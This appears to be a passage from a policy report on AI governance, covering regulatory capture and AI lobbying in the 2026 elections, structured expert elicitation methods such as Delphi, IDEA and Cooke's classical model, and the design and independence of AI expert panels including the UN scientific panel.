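A different accusation is that talk of extreme risk serves the largest developers. Expensive safety rules could keep smaller competitors out, as the economist George Stigler argued about regulation in general in 1971. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Yew and Judge, makes the related argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI firms. AI companies could plausibly seek strict rules to keep out competitors, but there is little evidence that they do. Only three of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a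 single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, but concedes that they have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

Even if strict rules did help large companies, that would not prove that the companies had caused them. Carpenter and Moss criticise this inference in the case of American limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms that had already paid to comply stopped asking for changes, and one economist concluded that they wanted to keep out newcomers. But the rules could have survived through inertia or public support. Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some made by companies and investors with a stake in the outcome.

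A third accusation is that philanthropies concerned about catastrophic risk have placed sympathetic staff in government. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence, so their interviews can neither confirm nor refute this, but they describe how such an arrangement works. Outside organisations pay for some government roles that have no public funding. Companies have paid for congressional staff with technical backgrounds, and a former staffer said that this expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be capture, or it could come from understanding the technology better. The same ambiguity would apply if a foundation's fellows made an office more worried about loss of control. In either case, the office can disclose who pays the salary and ask someone with different funding to review the staff member's advice.

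### Spending on the 2026 elections

According to ynet (2026), an Israeli news site drawing on a Politico investigation, the fight over money began with a failed attempt to stop state regulation. In May 2025, technology companies used their influence with the Trump administration to promote a clause in a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Because the companies tried to get the rule but failed, this was not capture.

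In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI set up Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund, to deter legislators from slowing AI down. Birhane and colleagues appear to refer to the same fund, but they name OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead of the company. The former congressman Brad Carson founded Public First, a network that supports regulation. The pro-regulation side outspent its opponents in the midterm elections.

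| | Groups that support regulation | Groups that support the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race in New York | $19 million | $8 million |

Bores, the leading pro-regulation candidate, lost his Democratic primary in June despite that advantage. The campaign did better in November, when Democrats won four Republican districts it had targeted, though they may have won for other reasons. All these figures come from one news article, and an official should check them against the groups' legal filings before relying on them.

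Anthropic, a frontier developer, supplied much of the money behind the campaign for regulation, giving about $40 million to organisations linked to Public First. This is therefore not a contest between industry and the public. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to cope with them better than its competitors. A legislator should know about both possibilities before treating Public First as independent.

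The campaign's organisers also turned an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about jobs, children's safety online and, above all, noisy data centres that use a lot of electricity. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the latest election cycle. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor in their choice. That figure combines two subjects, so it doesn't show how many of these voters want Congress to deal with loss of control over AI. Donors who worry mainly about catastrophe may have helped elect people with a mandate to regulate electricity use.

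### Two cases: the European code and the White House accord

Companies helped draft the code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues, citing another report, say that successive drafts became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. Earlier, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had joined the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the Act itself that would have exempted the company.

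This is suggestive, and Europe at least has a statute to compare the code with. The Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so optional human rights protections look like a departure from it. But the Act also aims to promote the use of AI, and the drafters may have believed that a lighter code would persuade more companies to sign, or that the law did not support a binding duty. Proving capture would require finding out who asked for each passage to be weakened and asking the drafters why they agreed. The same questions apply to the EU's later decision to postpone some of the Act's duties.

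In September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. The accord leaves room for later regulation. The companies gain from a promise that nobody can enforce in court. But Trump already opposed anything that might hold the industry back, so he might have chosen a voluntary accord without any pressure. Many AI leaders had also said that autumn that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development. The accord is consistent with regulatory capture, but it is equally consistent with the president and the companies having agreed from the start.

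A leaked draft bill has since given a better idea of what some companies want from a binding law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the draft, which Anthropic had shared privately with legislators. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics also thought its threshold for blocking a dangerous model was too high ever to be met. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill. The episode shows why officials should compare a company's public position with the text it gives legislators.

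### Signs of capture and what to do about them

Carpenter complains that nobody has agreed on a set of warning signs. The cases above suggest some, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exempts one company or a small group | Their products may be less dangerous | Ask who proposed the exemption and what evidence they supplied |
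| Each draft moves closer to what one group wants | The first draft may have gone beyond the law | Match every change to the comments and meetings that came before it |
| An agency measures a risk only as companies do | There may be no better measure | Pay an outside team to propose one |
| An agency rarely enforces a rule | Companies may be complying, or the agency may lack staff | Compare the number of complaints with the number of investigations |
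| Officials often leave to work for companies they oversaw | Few other employers need their skills | Compare their decisions with those of colleagues who stayed |

Lax enforcement is easy to overlook because the rules stay the same. An expert at a foundation told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had broken some established rules for as long as ten years because enforcement staff did not understand what was happening. The expert cited Facebook, which had enabled housing advertisements that targeted people by race.

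An agency can make several of these checks easier by publishing, with each draft, a list of who asked for which changes and why it agreed or refused. Disclosure alone probably won't be enough. Most of the experts in the interview study doubted that transparency would curb industry influence, and one thought that publishing lists of lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Bringing in other groups before the first draft is written may do more good, because that draft determines what everyone argues about later. But wider consultation takes time, and AI models change quickly.

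US senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, look for regulatory capture. Carpenter calls this a good start because they have the powers to trace who influenced a decision, but he worries that they are already too busy. He suggests an executive order that sets clear criteria for measuring capture. He thinks courts are badly suited to the task, and warns that universities depend on companies and governments for money.

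Governments also need their own experts. Officials who can't evaluate a company's claims have to accept them or ignore them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that hasty AI laws make regulatory capture more likely because legislators turn to the dominant companies for the knowledge they lack. Many people with that knowledge work for those companies. A long ban on moving between government and industry would reduce conflicts of interest but discourage some of the best candidates from joining government. Wei and colleagues suggest more strictly enforcing existing limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and training ethics officers to recognise conflicts of interest in the AI industry.

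Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They are responding partly to a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. They point out that the stockbrokers' body enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency, and that no comparable law or agency exists for AI. Opponents reply that a central regulator would give every interest group a single body to lobby. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts pressure from developers and from lawyers, universities, health care companies and others whose income AI threatens.

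Both sides could be right, since an agency with its own experts would depend less on companies for information but also be more worth influencing. Carpenter and Moss offer some reason to prefer an imperfect regulator to none. They note that regulation has made food, bank deposits, air and water safer despite constant pressure from special interests, and Carpenter thinks capture alone is rarely a good enough reason to dismantle a regulatory system.

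## Collecting and combining expert judgement

A regulator may need to know how likely a criminal group is to produce working malware with the help of a new model, but have no test or record that answers the question. It can ask experts, but an informal meeting tends to produce the opinion of the most senior or most confident person. Structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements, is designed to prevent this. It takes more work than an ordinary survey because participants have to state how uncertain they are and explain their answers.

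### Delphi and IDEA

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), its core principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A typical study has five steps:

1. The organiser sends every expert the same precisely worded questions.
2. The experts answer privately and give reasons.
3. The organiser circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
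4. The experts revise their answers, and the organiser repeats the last two steps until the answers settle.
5. The organiser reports the final answers, often as a median and a range.

Anonymity in a Delphi study makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one. But an expert whose answer is far from the median may move towards it just to avoid standing out. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises Delphi for eliminating uncertainty by forcing agreement. This is a fair criticism of studies that continue until everyone agrees.

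The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of Delphi that doesn't aim for agreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a process in which experts first study the background material and make private estimates, with written reasons. They then discuss the points on which they differ most and make a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the results. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

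Under IDEA, experts answer each question with four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. An expert might answer 2%, 30%, 10% and "80% sure". People asked for a range at a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, usually make it too narrow. Letting them choose the level reduces this overconfidence.

The main drawback is the effort required. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert had to give 50 estimates for a single model of ransomware risk, with a range and reasons for every one. Such a study has at least two rounds, so it takes weeks or months.

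### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model", which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Governments and international bodies have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 48 experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016, and the answer was 200.

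For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

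calibration = P(χ² > 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p))

Here N is the number of seed questions, p is the share of true answers that each band should contain, s is the share it did contain, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the information score is Σ p ln(p ÷ r), where r is the share of the question's range of values that a band covers. The organiser averages these scores over the questions. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's 90% ranges.

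An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The table shows invented results for ten seed questions, with no cut-off.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | Under 1% |
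| Vague | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 19% |

The overconfident expert gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten true answers fell outside them.

Finding suitable seed questions is difficult. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend questions on the same subject as the real ones, in exactly the same format, and ideally with answers that will appear soon after the study. For AI-enabled fraud, a regulator could ask about figures in a police report due next month. For loss of control, it could ask only about related matters, such as the results of future safety tests, and experts who predict those well may not be good at judging the risk of loss of control.

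### Whether performance weights work

Cooke's method needs seed questions only if experts differ in skill, and there is strong evidence that they do. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three-quarters of the experts were poorly calibrated by the usual statistical test. To check whether luck explained the differences, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy ranked in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by luck alone.

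It is less clear how much performance weights improve the combined answer. In an older set of 45 studies, they beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same seed questions to set and judge the weights, and judged them by the method's own scoring formula.

Later comparisons set the weights with about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), and in 42 of the 49 studies in the larger set. Earlier tests, which removed one question at a time, gave conflicting results, though Colson and Cooke argue that this technique is biased against performance weights. Cooke co-wrote both of the favourable papers about his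 own method, but he has made the data public.

Even in the results that favour performance weights, the weighted combinations were less well calibrated on the held-back questions, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. A safety regulator might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce, since an overconfident estimate of a severe harm can be worse than a vague one.

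In a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that simple performance weights reduced errors on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. The usual version of the method, which also searches for the cut-off that scores best on the seed questions, gained little or nothing because it put almost all the weight on one or two experts. Ten seed questions may also be too few to tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements.

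A regulator without good seed questions can still get most of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and weighting the experts equally. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.46 times that from combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times that from combining them with performance weights. (The paper reports the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a 39% reduction.) On the *Salmonella* question, the average of the medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true answer of 200.

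The regulator should average the experts' probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, where both experts think the quantity is very unlikely to lie.

### Three experts, one published figure

Often a regulator wants the probability of a single event. Suppose, with invented figures, that three experts put the chance of a certain AI disaster at 0.1%, 2% and 20%. The mean is 7.4% and the median is 2%. A third method converts each probability to odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability:

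(0.001 ÷ 0.999) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.0000051

The cube root, about 0.0172, is the geometric mean of the odds and corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. The table shows how much each method depends on one extreme answer.

| Method | Original answers | If the highest answer were 60% | If the lowest answer were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.4% | 20.7% | 7.3% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
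| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 3.0% | 0.17% |

The mean is defensible if any of the three experts could be right and the regulator cannot tell which. It is also the natural choice for calculating an expected loss. But one expert's estimate accounts for about 90% of the mean in this example, so an expert who wants to influence policy can shift it a lot by exaggerating.

The median protects against exaggeration and careless mistakes. But with only three experts, it is one person's answer, and it would stay at 2% even if the most worried expert became certain of disaster.

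The geometric mean of odds suits experts who are each fairly reliable but differ by orders of magnitude, because it gives a tenfold difference in odds the same importance at any level. If all the experts respond in the same way to new evidence, the regulator also gets the same result whether it combines their answers before or after they update. But one very confident sceptic can pull the result close to zero. Commenters on the forum essay *Dissolving AI Risk* debated which method should be the default, and one who favoured the geometric mean of odds accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean.

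Any of these figures would mislead if the regulator published it alone. Two of the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 200, and a reader who saw only "2%" would assume much more agreement. The regulator should publish every estimate without names, with each expert's range and reasons, so that others can combine them differently. In the LEAP survey, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from individual experts' uncertainty. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single-number forecasts sometimes miss by enormous amounts, and shows by simulation that averages of such forecasts may never stabilise, even as more experts are added.

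### Elicitation for AI thresholds

Researchers have begun to use these methods to connect test scores with real harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* used IDEA with cybersecurity experts. The researchers showed them the hardest task in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, that an imaginary model could solve. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The researchers repeated this with harder tasks to relate benchmark performance to risk. The two December 2025 papers mentioned earlier extended the approach from this single step to models of how a whole attack unfolds.

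A regulator could use the results to set a threshold. Suppose experts estimate that a criminal group has a 10% chance of success without AI, a 12% chance with a model that solves an easy task, and a 25% chance with one that solves a hard task. If ministers require extra safeguards for any model that more than doubles the risk, a model that solves the hard task should have them.

Such estimates can be badly wrong, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices were. Any fault in the benchmark would carry over into the threshold.

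*Scalable Delphi* investigates replacing the human panel with language models, which would save much time. This is now plausible for ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that professional forecasters did better than the best AI programs, but not significantly. But officials often need conditional forecasts, such as how much a proposed rule would reduce a risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A regulator using language models would also be relying on companies' products to estimate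 how dangerous those products are.

### Forecasters' record on AI

The adversarial collaboration followed the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

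| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results all reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four unrelated errors would be. Forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024. It cost $7.50.

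Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than they would have by predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of the combined forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-term risk. A minister therefore can't use these results to decide whether to trust the people who consider extinction likely or those who consider it very unlikely.

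More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, LEAP asked for predictions of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the institute's median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. One reason for caution, raised in a reader's comment, is that the score represented only five of 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

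Another forecast can be tested soon. LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. However, the scoring problems METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol could make the outcome hard to judge.

An official can reasonably adjust expert forecasts of benchmark scores upward, since the known errors are mostly underestimates. That doesn't justify raising the experts' estimates of catastrophic risk by the same amount, because that risk also depends on what people do with the models and how well safeguards work.

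### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of such estimates. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify the number to those who doubt it. An astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but there are no comparable past cases or established theory for estimating the chance that AI causes extinction. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

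A forecaster's good record on other questions also cannot settle whether to believe them over someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the other was better.

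That calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions about events of every likelihood. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. About five of the events would happen, whereas the second forecaster would have predicted ten. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the objection still applies to forecasts of one.

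Defenders of forecasting reply that a decision about a risk implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a minister rejects the £50 million safeguard against a £10 billion harm, from the earlier example, because the risk is "speculative". On a simple comparison of costs, that decision makes sense only if the safeguard would reduce the chance of the harm by less than half a percentage point. Describing the risk with words such as "unlikely" leaves that assumption unstated, and people interpret such words differently.

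Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay contains hidden estimates of this kind. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commented that such deep uncertainty should rule out that claim too. They also mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They think this figure is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a limit near 0.015%.

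The reply shows that officials can't avoid making assumptions about likelihood, but it doesn't show that an expert's guess is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a pooled estimate of extinction risk can't justify a costly restriction by itself. They accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on the labour market, because those forecasters build up a track record. There is still a case for asking experts about extinction, because their written reasons and ranges can expose assumptions that someone can check.

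As noted earlier, an expert's estimate depends on how strongly they expect society to respond. Better questions can reduce this problem too. A regulator should ask each expert for two estimates, one if a proposed rule takes effect and one if it doesn't. Two experts who put the risk at 20% and 0.1% might both expect the rule to halve it, or the more worried one might think the rule useless.

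## Convening expert panels and writing consensus reports

Governments often rely on an assessment panel, a group of experts who review the thousands of papers behind expert estimates and report what is agreed, disputed and unknown. Whoever sets up a panel has to decide who appoints the members, who may sit on it, what it covers, how it records dissent, who approves the text and how often it reports. These decisions affect the findings. If every government has to consent to the text, for example, the panel may leave out results that another panel would have published.

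### How the climate panel works

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Every five to seven years it assesses published research, but it does none of its own. It has completed six assessments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC chooses its authors. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a committee called the Bureau selects from them by expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. The authors settle findings by discussion rather than by vote, meeting repeatedly until they agree on a wording, or at least on how to describe their disagreement.

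Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments both review the second. The authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. Its physical science group received 78,007 comments on its 2021 report. The review process makes it hard for authors to ignore an awkward objection, but it is also one reason an assessment takes years.

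Under a 2010 IPCC guidance note, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where authors can estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

Rating the amount of evidence and the level of expert agreement on separate scales would be useful for AI, because experts can agree when evidence is thin and disagree when it is plentiful. The ratings below are only illustrations, based on research described earlier.

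| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use cloned voices and faked video to steal money | Robust | High |
| The models of mid-2025 gave novices no large boost in the laboratory | Limited (one large trial, in which few people finished) | Medium |
| AI has reduced employment among young workers in exposed jobs | Medium (several studies with conflicting results) | Low |
| People will lose control of an advanced AI system this century | Limited | Low |

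A minister who heard only that experts were "uncertain" about the last three claims would miss the differences between them. Another trial would help with the second claim, but for the third, someone needs to explain why the existing studies conflict.

### What government approval gains and loses

The part of an IPCC report that most officials read is the Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line. The scientists can veto any change that contradicts the research. This makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, and Bommasani cites a study that found the approved summary has a "perceived binding force" in climate negotiations.

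The veto protects against false statements, but it doesn't stop governments from leaving out true ones. In 2014, they removed from one summary the charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Critics cited by Bommasani also argue that the search for consensus favours expected outcomes, for which authors can agree on numbers, over extreme ones. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures excluded any acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the published research contained no agreed way to estimate it. The summary mentioned the omission, but a planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have been wrong. An AI panel would face this problem more often, since experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

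The IPCC's checks on its authors have also been criticised. National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests* summarises a Guardian investigation of the 223 lead authors who are assessing ways to limit emissions for the next report. The reporters identified 20 cases of strong concern, 11 involving authors with links to Saudi Arabia. One author has worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco since 2022, but the IPCC lists him under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post. In March 2026 the IPCC's committee had reported no conflicts of interest among the authors. An oil company's scientist may know a lot about energy, but readers can't take his employer into account if the author list doesn't mention it.

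### Three AI panels

Three bodies now do similar work on AI. The table compares them with the IPCC.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Bureau, from nominations | The UK chose the chair, who leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission |
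| Who may sit | Experts with any employer | Over 100 experts, including the advisers | 40 experts, including company staff | Only experts independent of AI providers |
| Scope | Climate science, effects and responses | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | General-purpose models under the AI Act |
| Dissent | Fixed terms for confidence, and alternative views in the text | Descriptions of disagreement in the text | A general disclaimer | The Commission sets the procedure |
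| Who approves the text | The authors, and governments for the summary | The writers | The members | The panel |
| How often | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Whenever the panel has grounds for an alert |

Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but the writers have full discretion over its content and make no recommendations. The 2025 edition had 96 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The 2026 edition was published even though the United States declined to back it. Under the IPCC's rules, which require governments to approve each summary by consensus, one determined country could have delayed publication for a long time. But a government that has not approved a report is also freer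 to ignore it, which matters here because most of the leading AI developers are American.

The writers may use research that has not been peer-reviewed. They judge sources by their originality, their impact and how openly they describe their methods and limitations. Bommasani considers the report the best review of evidence available for AI policy, though he was one of its writers in 2025.

The EU's panel has a narrower job than the other two AI panels, but more power. Under the AI Act, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's criteria for extra duties. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, but it can also do nothing.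 The panel may also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. The other two panels have no legal way to get information that companies keep private.

Members of the EU panel must publish a declaration of interests. The ban on ties to AI providers removes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it excludes people with inside knowledge of the models. It is too early to tell how well the arrangement works. The members first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

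### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025 and appointed the members to three-year terms in February 2026. They include 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, according to the United Nations. On 3 March they elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It published the report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva five days later. A fuller report will follow for the next such meeting, in May 2027.

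The General Assembly's resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the panel left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. A minister who wants a complete view of AI and security will need another source.

The UN report and the International AI Safety Report are not independent of each other. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Four other members of the UN panel contributed to the 2025 safety report, as did the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. The UN report repeatedly cites the 2026 safety report. If both reports give the same warning, officials should count it as little more than one piece of evidence.

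### Independence from states and donors

A week after the UN report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that nobody could tell whether governments filter the panel's text or whether the panel sets its own agenda. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so they can't easily be dismissed as opponents of the project.

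Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN's AI panel and left its rules of procedure open in the founding resolution, Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke formerly negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. At the IPCC, by contrast, all member states meet to decide the rules on conflicts of interest and report preparation.

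The panel does not appear to have replied publicly to Tucker and colleagues, but its report already addresses part of their complaint. The panel says that it had full discretion over the content and that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. These protections are sensible, but readers have to take them on trust. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence it receives and its replies to outside experts.

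An earlier proposal from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have given states a visible role through a 40-state council that reviewed the experts' draft and could add footnotes. A government could then have recorded an objection without removing the finding, whereas in 2014 governments cut the IPCC's charts.

The other worry is money. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology sector. It doesn't give amounts or conditions, and it had published no declarations of its members' interests. The members include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They describe how three other bodies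 handle members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. They recommend something close to the European Medicines Agency's approach, and the IPCC's recent troubles support that choice.

On 25 September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The report is a good reason to demand itemised declarations of interest, but it doesn't establish that the ties changed any finding. The panel's central warning was that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities,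 and a panel that wanted to please AI investors would probably not have chosen that message. Officials should still check which members had ties and which passages they worked on.

### Recording dissent

The General Assembly asked the panel to document disagreements as well as consensus. The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures disagreement that readers should see.

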